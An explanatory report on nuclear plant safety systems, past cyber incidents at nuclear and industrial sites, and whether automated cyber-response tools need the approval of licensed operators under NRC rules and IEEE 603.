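# Human authority over automated cyber response at nuclear power plants

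## What do a nuclear plant's safety systems do, and where could a cyberattack touch them?

A nuclear power plant splits uranium atoms in a reactor and uses the heat to make steam, which drives a turbine and generator. Digital equipment runs more of this process than it used to, so plant owners now have to defend it against cyberattack. Some security software can act on a suspected attack without a new human decision, for instance by cutting a computer off from the network. This is called automated cyber response. Human authority is the rule that a named, qualified person must decide first and can stop or reverse the action. Disconnecting an office computer by mistake might lose someone an afternoon's work, but at a nuclear plant the disconnected machine might help cool the reactor or give operators their best view of it. Who should decide therefore depends a good deal on what the equipment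 does.

Safety systems shut the reactor down, cool it or contain radioactivity when something goes wrong. These jobs come from the design standard of the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which requires a plant to be able to control the chain reaction, remove heat from the fuel and confine radioactive material in all conditions, including accidents.

*Nuclear Safety*, a lecture from Brigham Young University's reactor design course, lists a plant's typical safety systems. The reactor protection system stops the chain reaction by driving neutron-absorbing control rods into the core. This rapid shutdown is called a reactor trip, or scram. The emergency core cooling system injects water if, for example, pressure in the cooling circuit falls too low. Diesel generators and batteries supply electricity when the normal supply fails. The plant contains radioactivity with metal cladding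 around the fuel, a containment structure around the reactor, and ventilation systems that filter the air.

### Why shutdown does not end the danger

A reactor trip stops the chain reaction in seconds, but the fuel stays hot. Fission leaves behind unstable atoms that go on decaying, and the heat they give off is decay heat. *Modeling Decay Heat with a Simplified Depletion Chain in OpenMC* (2026) puts it at 6 to 7 per cent of a reactor's power, or 180 to 210 megawatts (MW) for a reactor that produces 3,000 MW of heat. It fades quickly at first and then very slowly. A textbook approximation, usually credited to the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner, describes the decline:

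$$\frac{P}{P_0} = 0.066\left[t^{-0.2} - (t+T)^{-0.2}\right]$$

Here $P$ is the decay heat, $P_0$ the reactor's power before shutdown, $t$ the seconds since shutdown and $T$ the seconds the reactor had been running. BYU gives the same formula in slightly different notation, with the numbers used to derive the constant. At $t$ seconds after a fission, its products release about $2.66\,t^{-1.2}$ MeV per second (MeV is a unit of energy on the atomic scale). A reactor that has run steadily for $T$ seconds contains the products of fissions of every age between $t$ and $t+T$, and integrating over those ages gives 13.3 times the bracket. Dividing 13.3 by the roughly 200 MeV that each fission itself yields gives 0.0665.

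For a 3,000 MW (thermal) reactor after a year at full power, the formula gives about 119 MW ten seconds after shutdown, 32 MW after an hour, 14 MW after a day and between 7 and 8 MW after a week. Fourteen megawatts is enough to boil away about six kilograms of water every second.

These numbers are rough. Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat*, a technical note on spent fuel from research reactors, warns that formulas of this type overpredict, though by no more than a factor of two. In the first minutes after shutdown, the formula can instead underpredict, because it leaves out the heat from fissions that late-emerging neutrons cause after the rods go in. In BYU's worked example, these fissions supply about 6 per cent of full power just after shutdown and under 2 per cent after 100 seconds.

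Operators or automatic systems have to keep cooling the core for a long time after the reactor trips. *SCADA Fusion With Commercial Fission* (Horner, 2018) gives the standard American example. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a core melted although the reactor had already shut down, because of equipment failures, design flaws and operator error. The cleanup took about 12 years and cost $973 million. Tripping the reactor isn't enough to make a plant under cyberattack safe, because the plant still needs pumps, valves, electricity and trustworthy readings for days at least.

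### From the sensor to the business network

Plants measure and regulate all this with instrumentation and control (I&C): sensors, logic, and actuators such as valves and motors. In a pressurised water reactor, for example, hot water from the core passes through a steam generator, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. The plant must keep the water level in the steam generator within bounds, and *Cyber security in the nuclear industry* (Ayodeji, Mohamed and colleagues, 2023) describes how. A sensor converts the level into a small electric current, and a controller compares that signal with the desired level and moves a valve to let in more or less water. The reading also travels over a network to a screen in the control room.

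The IAEA's 2020 technical report NR-T-3.30 arranges this equipment in layers. Layer 0 contains the sensors and actuators, and layer 1 contains the devices that pass their signals along. Layer 2 automates the process and the safety functions. Control-room staff watch and operate the plant through the systems in layer 3, and layer 4 contains technical management and business systems. Sorting the equipment by its job is more useful for understanding what an attack could do.

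| Equipment | What it does | What could follow if an attacker corrupts it |
|---|---|---|
| Protection system | Compares readings with safety limits, trips the reactor, starts emergency cooling | Protection fails to act, or acts for no reason |
| Control systems | Hold levels, pressures and power steady in normal running | The plant leaves its normal range and the protection system has to step in |
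| Operator displays | Show the state of the plant in the control room | Operators decide on a wrong or incomplete picture |
| Plant computer | Collects readings from across the plant | Displays and calculations that rely on it fail or mislead |
| Business network | Holds email, procedures and engineering documents | Usually no direct effect on the reactor, but useful information for a later attack |

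The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adds to this list security equipment, such as the computers that control access to vital areas, and the equipment that notifies outside officials in an emergency. US rules require a plant to protect its critical digital assets, which are the digital devices on which a safety, security or emergency function depends. A single plant can have more than a thousand digital assets of all kinds, according to Horner, though the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute says that most have no connection to radiological safety.

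### Why one attack could defeat several backups

Designers assume that parts of a safety system will break, so they build in redundancy, meaning several channels that do the same job. For example, four channels might each measure the same pressure, with the reactor tripping when any two of them read too high. A single faulty channel then can't prevent a needed trip or cause a false one.

This works well as long as the channels fail independently. In an invented example, each channel has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when the plant needs it. The trip fails only if three or four channels fail together, which happens about four times in a million. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that a shared software flaw disables all four at once, that flaw is about 25 times as likely to stop the trip as all the independent failures combined. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and adding a fifth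 identical channel would do almost nothing to prevent it.

Their main remedy is diversity, which means doing the same job with different technology so that a single flaw is less likely to affect every system. Some plants back up the main protection system with a second, differently built one. But the IAEA notes that different manufacturers may use the same third-party software, in which case seemingly unrelated products share its vulnerabilities.

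A cyberattack is worse than an ordinary common-cause failure in one respect, because the attacker may be deliberately looking for the shared weakness. The same IAEA report warns that one attack could affect several channels of a protection system, diverse protection systems, or a control system together with the protection system meant to catch its errors. The plant could then enter a condition that its safety analysis does not cover, because that analysis treats the lines of defence as independent. The IAEA advises engineers to confirm that their existing protections would cope with an attack, rather than assume it.

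### What changes when digital equipment replaces analogue

In many older plants, analogue protection equipment provides a backstop against cyberattack, though owners kept it for other reasons. Choi, Gallagher and Harry (2020), in *An Effect-Centric Approach to Assessing the Risks of Cyber Attacks*, report that many second-generation plants in Japan, Europe and the United States had added digital equipment to their control systems but kept the original analogue equipment for protection. Keeping it spared owners the cost of replacement and the uncertainty of getting regulatory approval. The Oconee plant in South Carolina was one exception, using digital components for some safety-related functions. Newer designs, including plants in China, Finland and the United Arab Emirates, relied on digital instrumentation and control throughout. These findings date from early 2020, and old analogue parts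 become harder and more expensive to maintain every year.

Someone generally has to reach the cabinet to alter an analogue protection circuit. The IAEA's 2018 guidance, *Computer Security of Instrumentation and Control Systems at Nuclear Facilities*, explains that designers once gave computer security little thought because they assumed that rigid, isolated hardwired systems with almost no outside communication were invulnerable. Digital devices can be reprogrammed, are connected to one another, and make plants more alike. Components and communication protocols common across many industries have known weaknesses, so an attack designed for a different kind of factory could also affect a nuclear plant that uses them.

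Choi and colleagues try to quantify the value of analogue equipment. They multiply the digital shares of all the systems along an attack's path, so one wholly analogue system makes the score zero. This reflects the value of keeping an analogue readout beside a digital display. The score is crude when no system is wholly analogue, because a half-digital system is not half as easy to attack as a fully digital one.

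### One-way gateways

If the equipment is digital, the next best protection is to control what can reach it. A one-way gateway, or data diode, lets data leave a protected network and physically prevents any from entering. A common design has a light source on the protected side and a light sensor on the other, with nothing to carry a signal back. Ordinary network software needs replies, so the gateway also needs software to substitute for them. This software replicates databases and imitates the servers and devices on the far side, according to the *unidirectional gateway* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute. An engineer in the business office can then look up a pump's temperature in a copy of the plant's data without connecting to the plant's network.

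A firewall does a similar job by following rules, but people can set those rules wrongly. Once it permits a connection, data may also flow both ways. The IAEA therefore prefers one-way links for the most critical functions, on the principle that a less trusted system should never be able to write to a more trusted one.

A gateway protects only the path it sits on. Maintenance staff still connect equipment directly to protected systems, and Horner calls it optimistic to believe that an isolated network stays isolated, since connections can change from day to day. The gateway also limits defenders, because security software outside it can watch the outgoing data but cannot send a command back in. A tool meant to act on protected equipment therefore has to run inside the protected network, where it is one more piece of software that could go wrong.

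### Three kinds of harm

Corrupted equipment can harm a plant in more than one way. The differences matter when evaluating a defensive tool, because the tool could cause the same harms by mistake.

- A safety function fails when the plant needs it. Emergency cooling does not start, for example.
- A safety function acts when the plant does not need it. The typical case is a spurious trip, a reactor trip with no real plant fault behind it. The plant loses its output and must rely on its cooling systems to remove decay heat.
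- Operators see false information, or none. In 2003 a computer worm cost staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio their safety display for nearly five hours.

The IAEA's 2018 guidance ranks a hidden alteration as the worst kind of compromise, where a system's design or function has changed and nobody has noticed. Unexpected behaviour that the operator can see comes second, and outright failure third. This order makes sense because plants expect equipment to fail and have spares and procedures ready, whereas people go on trusting a system if they don't know it has been altered. But the ranking is based on how a compromise shows itself, so it is a poor guide to how much damage follows. Emergency cooling that fails during a real leak, for example, is far more dangerous than a visible spurious trip during normal operation. The IAEA (2025) has drawn up a plan to revise the guidance, citing gaps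 and a mismatch with its newer publications.

### Automated cyber response and the reactor trip

Suppose monitoring software on a plant's control network detects a maintenance computer sending commands it has never sent before. The software immediately blocks the computer's connection, then alerts the security staff. This is an automated cyber response, and if the computer was compromised, the block may have prevented something serious. But if there was no attack, and the commands were part of a repair that nobody had told the security team about, the block could still do harm. If the same computer was also passing pump readings to the control room, the operators have lost those readings.

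Reactor trips are also automatic, so any objection to automated cyber response must rest on how it differs from a trip. A trip occurs when a physical measurement, such as pressure or temperature, crosses a limit that engineers set in advance, and it puts the reactor into a shutdown state for which the plant has cooling systems ready. An automated cyber response is instead triggered by a judgement that a pattern of data looks hostile. If it blocks a device, the effect depends on what that device was doing at the time, which the security software may have no way to detect.

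The IAEA's 2018 guidance allows for such tools. It treats continuous, automatic protection as an advantage of technical measures over locks or written procedures. It also advises taking care that a response does not impede a safety function or push a system outside its design basis, the conditions it was designed for. For the maintenance computer, someone would have to work out beforehand which readings pass through it, and whether the operators could manage without them during a repair, at full power and in the hours after a trip.

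## What have cyber incidents at nuclear sites shown so far?

Few cyber incidents at nuclear power plants are public, and none of those involved an attack that stopped a reactor's protection system from working. In the known cases, operators lost displays, intruders got into office computers, and problems on ordinary networks led to reactor shutdowns. As far as anyone has established, no attacker caused the shutdowns.

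### Davis-Besse: a worm takes out the displays

On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm, a self-copying program that was spreading across the internet, reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. It was not aimed at nuclear plants. The worm infected a widely used Microsoft database program and sent out so many copies of itself that computers on the site network could no longer communicate with each other, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Information Notice 2003-14* (2003). At 4:50 p.m. operators lost the safety parameter display, a screen showing the readings they need most in an emergency. At 5:13 p.m. they lost the plant process computer. The display was out for 4 hours 50 minutes and the computer for 6 hours 9 minutes.

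The control and protection systems and an analogue backup for the display kept working, according to HITBSecNews' *Slammer worm crashed Ohio nuke plant network* (2003). The NRC accepted that the losses had burdened the operators but did not consider the event significant.

It was partly luck that safety did not suffer. The reactor had been off since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the steel cap of the reactor vessel, and CBS News reported that the NRC considered this part of the reason. An NRC spokesman also pointed out that neither system was formally classified as safety equipment. But operators use both to follow pressure and temperature during an accident, so the classification is a poor guide to how much losing them would matter.

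The company's firewall would have stopped the worm, but a consultant's data line connected to the corporate network behind it, and the plant network was linked to the corporate one. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers hadn't heard of it. The NRC had also warned licensees about connections that bypass their defences, but the company's IT staff dealt with the warning without telling the engineers. *Cyber Security at Civil Nuclear Facilities* (Baylon, Brunt and Livingstone, 2015) reported a similar problem twelve years later. The study, written for the British policy institute Chatham House, drew on interviews with 30 practitioners and found that plant engineers and security staff often have difficulty communicating.

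Staff removed the worm by shutting down the infected server, because the worm existed only in the server's memory. They isolated the server from the network, installed the patch and reconnected it. An automated cyber response might well take the same steps. These steps carried little risk because the reactor was off, but at full power someone would first have had to find out what else depended on the server.

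### Browns Ferry and Hatch: shutdowns without an attacker

On 19 August 2006, unit 3 of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama lost both of its recirculation pumps, which drive water through the core. In a boiling water reactor, suddenly losing that flow can leave the core producing too much power for the water moving through it, and the reactor can become unstable. The operators tripped the reactor by hand, as plant procedures required.

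The controllers that set the speed of the pumps had stopped responding, as had the controller of a water-treatment unit on the same network. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Information Notice 2007-15* (2007) identifies the root cause as excessive network traffic. Every device on this kind of network must read each broadcast message, even those meant for other devices. Too many messages can make a device respond late or lock up. Tests at the site confirmed that the existing network could carry enough traffic to make the pump controllers fail.

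Nobody established where the traffic came from. News reports at the time blamed the water-treatment controller. The plant's owner could not rule that out, but the controller's supplier thought the controller's failure was probably another symptom of the flood of traffic. In a letter to Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2007) described the event as a control system failure. An outside attacker looks unlikely, since a spokesman for the owner told The Register (2007) that the network had no outside connection. If he was right, a one-way gateway at the edge of the network would have made no difference.

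After the trip, staff turned the controllers off and on, reset them and restarted the pump drives. They disconnected the pump controllers of units 2 and 3 from the network before restarting unit 3. The owner's longer-term remedy was to put firewalls in front of the vulnerable devices. Although all the equipment that failed was classed as non-safety, the NRC concluded that the event had "unnecessarily challenged the plant safety systems".

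Hatch 2, a reactor in Georgia, shut down automatically on 7 March 2008 after an engineer updated the software on one computer. The Washington Post reported in June 2008 that the computer was on the plant's business network and exchanged data in both directions with a control system. The new software synchronized data between the two, so when the engineer restarted the computer, it reset values on the control system. The plant's safety systems treated the missing values as a drop in the water that cools the fuel. The reactor stayed shut down for about two days.

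The plant's owner, Southern Company, said the emergency systems had worked as designed and that the plant had never been in danger. The engineer had not known that restarting one machine would reset the other. Staff later physically removed the connections between the affected servers. A one-way gateway would have helped here, because the harmful data travelled inwards from the business network.

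The trip at Hatch was spurious in the strict sense, since there was plenty of water and only the data were wrong. At Browns Ferry, however, the pumps had actually stopped and the reactor needed to shut down. Network trouble can therefore cause a genuine plant fault as well as a false alarm, even when all the affected devices are outside the safety systems.

An attack-detection tool could also mistake either incident for an attack. In its first minutes, a flood of traffic from a broken controller may look much like a deliberate one, and an authorised update that rewrites control data may look like tampering. Plant staff can ask whether anyone is doing maintenance, but software can take maintenance into account only if someone has given it the schedule and kept it up to date.

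### Korea Hydro and Kudankulam: intruders in the office

In December 2014 someone began publishing documents stolen from Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the state-controlled company that runs South Korea's reactors. The documents included plant drawings, manuals and employees' personal details. The thieves demanded that the company shut three reactors by Christmas and threatened further harm if it refused. The company kept the reactors running, saying that the stolen material was not critical and that its control systems were separate from the network the thieves had entered. Workers at its Wolsong plant took part in a cyberattack exercise on 22 December (Baylon et al.). Christmas passed without any disturbance at the reactors. In March 2015 South Korean prosecutors blamed North Korea, which denied it.

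The thieves had asked the company to shut down three reactors, and it declined. A company less sure of its control systems might have complied as a precaution, and the thieves would have stopped the reactors without tampering with them.

On 29 October 2019, an official at the Kudankulam plant in southern India dismissed reports of a malware infection and said that a cyberattack on the plant's control system was not possible. The next day the plant's owner, the Nuclear Power Corporation of India, confirmed that there had been malware in its systems. India's national computer emergency team had told the company about it on 4 September. The company said that the infected computer was on an administrative network, which was connected to the internet but isolated from the critical internal network, and that plant systems were unaffected.

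That account is plausible, but it comes from the company whose plant had issued a denial the day before, and no independent investigation is public. If the account is accurate, software could have cut off the infected computer immediately without putting the reactor at risk. The case for requiring a person to decide first is weakest on a network like this one.

### Stuxnet and the Saudi safety controllers

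The clearest examples of deliberate physical sabotage come from outside reactors. The Stuxnet worm, which security researchers discovered in 2010, changed the speed of the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz, in Iran, while showing operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, estimated that it might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Someone only had to carry the worm in on a flash drive, and Baylon and colleagues use the case to argue against what they call the myth that isolation from the internet protects nuclear facilities.

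Stuxnet damaged centrifuges, which have no hot core to cool as a reactor does, but its combination of physical damage and false information would be dangerous at any plant.

In 2017 attackers installed malware on the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. These controllers shut the process down if it becomes dangerous, roughly as a reactor protection system does. In an indictment made public in March 2022, the US Justice Department charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute over the attack. It alleged that the malware was designed to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal. Instead the malware caused faults, and the safety controllers shut the plant down twice. Investigators later said that staff had blamed the first shutdown on an equipment fault and restarted the plant while the intruders were still in its network.

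The Saudi case comes closest of any public case to the worst outcome at a reactor, in which the protection system does not act when the plant needs it. The controllers failed in the safe direction, but that seems to have been partly because the attackers made mistakes. The case is directly relevant to reactors because the NRC has approved a version of the same controller family for nuclear safety systems. The same attack might not work there, since a nuclear plant may have a second protection system of a different design and has stricter rules about who may alter the first. But the case shows that some attackers will target safety equipment and know enough to tamper with it.

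### A reporting rule that nobody has used

American licensees have had to report cyberattacks since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2015) issued rule 73.77. A plant must telephone the NRC within one hour of discovering an attack that harmed a safety, security or emergency function, or within four hours if the attack could have done so. The four-hour limit also covers suspected attacks by people with access to the protected systems, according to NRC guidance. The limit is eight hours for signs that someone is gathering intelligence for an attack. Plants must record weaknesses in their own cyber defences in the site's internal corrective action programme within 24 hours, according to the rule's text on FindLaw.

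In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) disclosed that no licensee had ever made a notification under the rule. It explained that licensees had instead used the older reporting routes for safety and security events. The NRC gives no count of those reports, so the public does not know how many cyber incidents have occurred at American plants since 2015.

The rule would also miss much of what has disturbed plants so far, because it covers attacks rather than all computer problems. The table applies the rule to the five cases at nuclear companies as if each had happened at an American plant today. The last column is a judgement based on the public facts.

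| Case | Known attacker or malware? | Would the cyber rule require a call to the NRC? |
|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, 2003 | Yes, an untargeted worm | Probably, because operators lost an emergency display |
| Browns Ferry 3, 2006 | None found | No, though the reactor trip itself is reportable |
| Hatch 2, 2008 | No, an authorised update | No, though the reactor trip itself is reportable |
| Korea Hydro, 2014 | Yes, data thieves | Only if the theft could have affected a protected function |
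| Kudankulam, 2019 | Yes, malware | Only if the infection could have affected a protected function |

The NRC now proposes to drop the separate notifications for cyber events and have licensees use their existing reporting routes, with the route depending on the function affected. This would be simpler, and the evidence of the past decade gives little reason to object. But cyber events would be scattered among other reports, and anyone counting them would have to read each report to see whether a computer was the cause. It is also less clear where a plant would report an attack that affected no function.

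### The risk in Britain in 2026

The best-known British case is a prosecution for poor security rather than for an incident. Sellafield, in north-west England, stores and treats nuclear waste and no longer generates power. The company that runs it pleaded guilty in June 2024 to failings in its computer security between 2019 and 2023, and a court fined it £332,500 that October. The failings included not arranging the yearly system checks that its approved security plan required. Inspectors had flagged the site repeatedly, according to *The nuclear industry is weak on cyber security* (2026), a trade-press article republished by the campaign group CND Salisbury.

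The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the regulator that brought the case, said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. This is only partly reassuring, because the missing checks might have found such evidence.

Inspectors have also found a shortfall at a working power station, Heysham 1 in Lancashire. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Heysham 1 inspection ID 53875* (2025) records an amber rating, which means the station should seek improvement. The station fell short on the risk assessments that its own specification required for certain computer systems. The inspectors called the shortfall significant but saw no significant or immediate threat.

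The regulator reached a similar verdict on the whole industry in the chief nuclear inspector's annual report of 8 October 2026. New Civil Engineer's *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026) quotes the report's finding that basic capability was improving but overall cyber maturity, meaning how well companies manage cyber security, was still below the level expected. The weak areas included governance, resourcing and reporting. Two years earlier, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Chief Nuclear Inspector publishes annual review of industry performance* (2024) welcomed a fall in the more significant cyber incidents reported to the regulator. That fall is hard to interpret when the regulator finds reporting weak. The 2024 announcement also shows that such incidents occur, though the public doesn't learn what they were.

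The British government's National Risk Register, its public list of the most serious risks to the country, used to have a separate entry for a cyberattack on civil nuclear sites. The 2026 edition merges that entry into a broader one for malicious attacks, according to *UK's nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats* (Pashby, 2026) in New Civil Engineer. The broader entry also warns that AI can automate attacks.

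EDF, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, replied by pointing to the details of the register's scenario. Normal operation stops until investigators have shown that critical safety and security systems are unaffected, and "the disruption is not a direct result of the attack". EDF has an obvious interest in stressing this, but it is quoting the government. The disruption in the official scenario comes from the response, because people stop normal operation while they can't yet be sure that the plant is sound. A tool that helped them establish this sooner would be valuable even if it never blocked anything.

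In July 2026, a cyberattack took a non-nuclear British power plant offline for four days, with no noticeable effect on the country's electricity supply. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a minister confirmed the attack had affected a "small-scale energy generator" but did not name the site. The link to Iran comes from unnamed sources quoted in the press, and nobody has published an account of how the attack worked.

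This attack is weak evidence about reactors, because a small generator has none of a nuclear plant's layers of protection and its owner can usually turn it off and leave it off. It is more useful as evidence about reporting. The Times' *Iranian cyberattack on power plant was a 'warning shot'* (2026) reports that, according to a government source, the site was far below the size at which generators must by law notify the government of cyber activity. The government heard about this attack anyway, but it may not hear about the next one at a site of that size. The public learned of this one only through the press, about a month later.

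### How much can so few cases support?

Baylon and colleagues argue that nuclear sites disclose incidents so rarely that nobody can judge the extent of the problem, and that people in the industry may come to believe there are few incidents. The study's foreword goes further. It assumes that nuclear companies behave like those in other industries, and so treats the known cases as the visible part of a much more serious problem. That assumption may be wrong. Nuclear plants adopted digital equipment later than most industries, as the study notes, and they must report reactor trips whatever the cause, so they may really have had fewer incidents.

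A simple calculation shows how little the unused American rule can settle. Suppose that attacks serious enough to fall under the rule happen at random, on average $\lambda$ times a year across all American plants, and that licensees detect and report a share $d$ of them under the rule. The chance of no reports in $T$ years is

$$P(\text{no reports}) = e^{-\lambda d T}$$

Setting this to 5 per cent gives about $3/(dT)$ as the highest attack rate reasonably compatible with no reports. With perfect reporting over ten years, that is 0.3 attacks a year, or about one every three years. If licensees reported only one attack in ten under the rule, it would be three a year. Since licensees have been reporting through other routes, $d$ may be close to zero, in which case ten years without a report under the rule puts no useful limit on the rate.

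The public cases are also a skewed sample, because they are least likely to include the hidden alterations that the IAEA ranks worst. Trips caused by network faults tend to become public, since a reactor trip is hard to hide and the law requires a report. An alteration that never causes a trip may go unnoticed for years. Baylon and colleagues warn that a plant might not know of an attack until it was well under way.

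These cases don't show how often attackers get into nuclear plants, or whether a faster response would have stopped them. They are better evidence of what can disrupt a plant, which included excessive network traffic at Browns Ferry and a computer restart at Hatch. A security tool that cuts connections or resets machines could cause similar disruptions.

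## Which safety actions are automatic, and why are the others reserved for people?

Automatic equipment trips the reactor and starts emergency cooling, the most urgent safety actions at a nuclear plant. US rules have required this since 1971. People decide when to stop emergency cooling, when to restart the reactor and whether to depart from the licence in an emergency. Because some safety actions are already automatic, anyone who wants a person to approve every cyber response needs a better reason than the claim that people make every safety decision.

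### Protection that starts by itself

The basic American rule is General Design Criterion 20. It is one of the *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, which the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, added to its reactor regulations in February 1971. Companies applying to build a plant already had to submit its principal design criteria, and the new criteria gave them a common starting point.

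Criterion 20 requires the protection system to automatically start the systems that keep the fuel within its design limits during disturbances expected at least once in a plant's life. The protection system must also sense accident conditions and start the equipment that deals with them. The regulation lists a loss of power to all the recirculation pumps as an expected disturbance. Something close to this happened at Browns Ferry, although operators tripped the reactor by hand before the automatic system did.

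The NRC's *Standard Review Plan*, which guides the agency's reviewers, treats everything from the sensors to the final actuation devices, including software, as part of the trip system. Emergency cooling works similarly. In the AP1000, a Westinghouse pressurised water reactor, a serious leak requires a reactor trip and at least one other safety feature. According to the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, the protection system acts when selected plant measurements reach preset limits.

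The rules also require a backup in case a trip fails. Under section 50.62, a pressurised water reactor must have separate equipment that automatically starts the emergency water supply to the steam generators. This equipment must be diverse from the trip system at every stage from the sensor's output to the final device.

The NRC adopted this rule in 1984, the year after the automatic trip failed twice within four days at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey. Both times, circuit breakers that should have opened to release the control rods stayed closed, and operators tripped the reactor by hand. Salem is good evidence for having both automatic and manual protection. The NRC responded to the failures by requiring more automatic equipment.

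### Easy to start, hard to stop

More detailed requirements come from IEEE 603, a standard for safety systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. According to the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, applications since May 1999 must meet the 1991 edition of IEEE 603. Plants with construction permits from 1971 to 1999 may use that edition or an older standard, IEEE 279. Older plants may keep to the terms of their original licences.

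IEEE 603 makes automatic action the default and requires designers to justify any protective action they leave to people. Operators must also be able to start the automatic actions manually from the control room, in few steps and relying on as little equipment as possible.

Once a protective action begins, the equipment must complete it. If a leak lowers the pressure in the cooling circuit and emergency injection starts, the injection does not switch itself off when the pressure recovers, because IEEE 603 requires a deliberate act by an operator to return the system to normal. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) explains that an earlier standard, IEEE 279, already defined a protective function to include the "initiation and completion" of the action. But IEEE 603 also allows designs that let operators intervene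 deliberately before the action is complete.

A manual control that sends its signal through a digital protection computer does not work if that computer has failed. NRC staff told the agency's advisory committee that the NRC's 1973 guide to manual initiation needed revision, and one reason was that it did not address digital systems. Since 1993, NRC policy has called for a set of displays and manual controls that are independent of the protection computers and different in design. With these, operators should still be able to trip the reactor if an attack or a security tool disables the computers.

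These provisions make protection easier to start than to stop. Either a machine or a person can trip the reactor, but only a person may reset the protection afterwards. When an automated cyber response blocks a device in a safety system, it removes protection, even though its designers think of blocking as a protective step. The standard leaves that kind of removal to deliberate human action.

In December 2025, the NRC proposed adopting the 2018 edition of IEEE 603, but the regulation still named the 1991 edition in 2026. The 2018 edition adds a clause on common-cause failure. Only the first sentence of that clause would be binding, and it requires designers to address common-cause failures that could degrade or defeat a safety function.

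### The first half hour

Designers also avoid depending on operators immediately after a fault. In several countries, the convention is that a plant must stay safe in the safety analysis even if operators do nothing for the first 30 minutes. Operators may act sooner, and often do, but the convention gives them time to work out what has happened while dozens of alarms may be sounding.

Automatic systems have to remove all the decay heat released in the first 30 minutes after a trip without human help. For a 3,000 MW (thermal) reactor that has run for a year, the decay heat formula gives a total of about 88 billion joules over that time, enough to boil away 39 tonnes of water already at boiling point. At the end of the 30 minutes, the reactor is still giving off about 38 MW.

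The American standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, is more flexible than a rule that sets a single fixed time. According to a summary on GlobalSpec, a directory of engineering standards, it specifies the time requirements that an operator's action must meet before a safety analysis can count on it. If an action doesn't meet them, designers must automate it or change the system so that it is no longer needed. The 2019 edition covers how to calculate, validate and document the times, according to GlobalSpec.

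Engineers have long disagreed about which safety actions should be automatic. The NRC's *Issue 27* records that reviews of plant designs and emergency procedures had raised doubts about whether certain safety actions had to be automatic. The agency included the question in a wider study of operator actions, *Criteria for Safety Related Operator Actions*, which estimated that automating operator actions would cost $53.7 million in equipment and installation across newer and older plants. The study assumed no extra maintenance cost because the manual controls needed maintenance anyway.

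NRC guidance also gives replacing an automatic action with a manual one as an example of a change that calls for a human-factors review if it could be significant for safety.

The 30-minute convention concerns faults in the plant, so it is not a reason to automate cyber response for the first 30 minutes. If anything, a protection system that can operate unaided for that long gives security staff time to think, but only while the attack has not reached the protection system itself.

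### What only licensed people may do

Section 50.54 of the NRC's regulations reserves the reactor's controls for licensed operators and senior operators, with an exception for supervised trainees. The eCFR defines "controls" narrowly, as equipment whose manipulation "directly affects the reactivity or power level of the reactor". Reactivity measures whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away.

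The section also sets minimum staffing levels. A plant with one running reactor needs two senior operators and two operators on every shift. A senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and another licensed person must be at the controls. A senior operator must also be at the plant during recovery from an unplanned shutdown. Licensed people must therefore restart a reactor even when the automatic system tripped it by itself.

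People's widest power comes from paragraph (x), which allows a licensee to depart from its licence in an emergency. The action must be reasonable and immediately needed to protect the public, with no obvious alternative within the licence that would protect it equally well. Paragraph (y) requires at least a licensed senior operator to approve the departure beforehand, and the NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* clarifies that this is the lowest rank that may approve.

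It would be hard to give software the power to depart from the licence in advance. A departure is lawful only if no action within the licence would work as well, and someone has to judge that at the time. Anyone who could foresee the situation well enough to program a response could instead ask the NRC to add that response to the licence.

Most automated cyber responses would not be departures of this kind. Technical specifications, the part of the licence that lists which equipment must work, usually allow equipment to be out of service for a limited time if staff take certain steps. Staff can take those steps only if they know the equipment is out of service, so a tool that blocks it must alert the control room at once.

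### Would a security tool need an operator's consent?

Paragraph (j) of the same section extends the operators' authority to equipment other than the controls whose operation "may affect the reactivity or power level of a reactor". People may manipulate this equipment only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator present at the controls. A pump that feeds water to the steam generators is a likely example, because changing its flow changes how much heat leaves the reactor, which can alter the reactor's power.

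Whether this paragraph covers a security tool depends on what the tool can disconnect. Cutting off an infected office computer, like the one at Kudankulam, would normally not affect power and so would not need consent. Blocking the speed controller of a recirculation pump clearly would, since the Browns Ferry pumps stopped when their controllers did. Hatch is harder to classify. Restarting a business-network computer there shut the reactor down, so on a literal reading that computer was equipment whose operation could affect power.

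Changing a setting on a network switch may affect reactor power if the switch carries a pump's commands. Because the paragraph is about effects on the reactor, a vendor would have a weak defence in saying that its tool only changes the switch setting and never manipulates the pump.

Operators can consent less fully to a security tool that acts on its own than to the automatic controllers that already move valves all day without operator approval. A better argument for the tool is that operators consent to these controllers by knowingly leaving them in service, and perhaps could consent to the tool in the same way. But an operator who leaves a water-level controller on automatic knows which valve it moves and why, and can switch it to manual. The security tool might block any of several hundred devices for reasons the operator can't see.

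The case is stronger for a pre-authorised action on a short list of devices, if the operators know the list and learn of each block immediately. The paragraph requires knowledge as well as consent, so a tool that acted without telling them would be hard to defend even if someone had approved it beforehand. The wording does not settle the matter, so a licensee that wanted certainty would have to ask the NRC. It could avoid the question by keeping the tool away from anything that might alter power, but judging by Hatch, finding out what depends on each device is a large part of the work.

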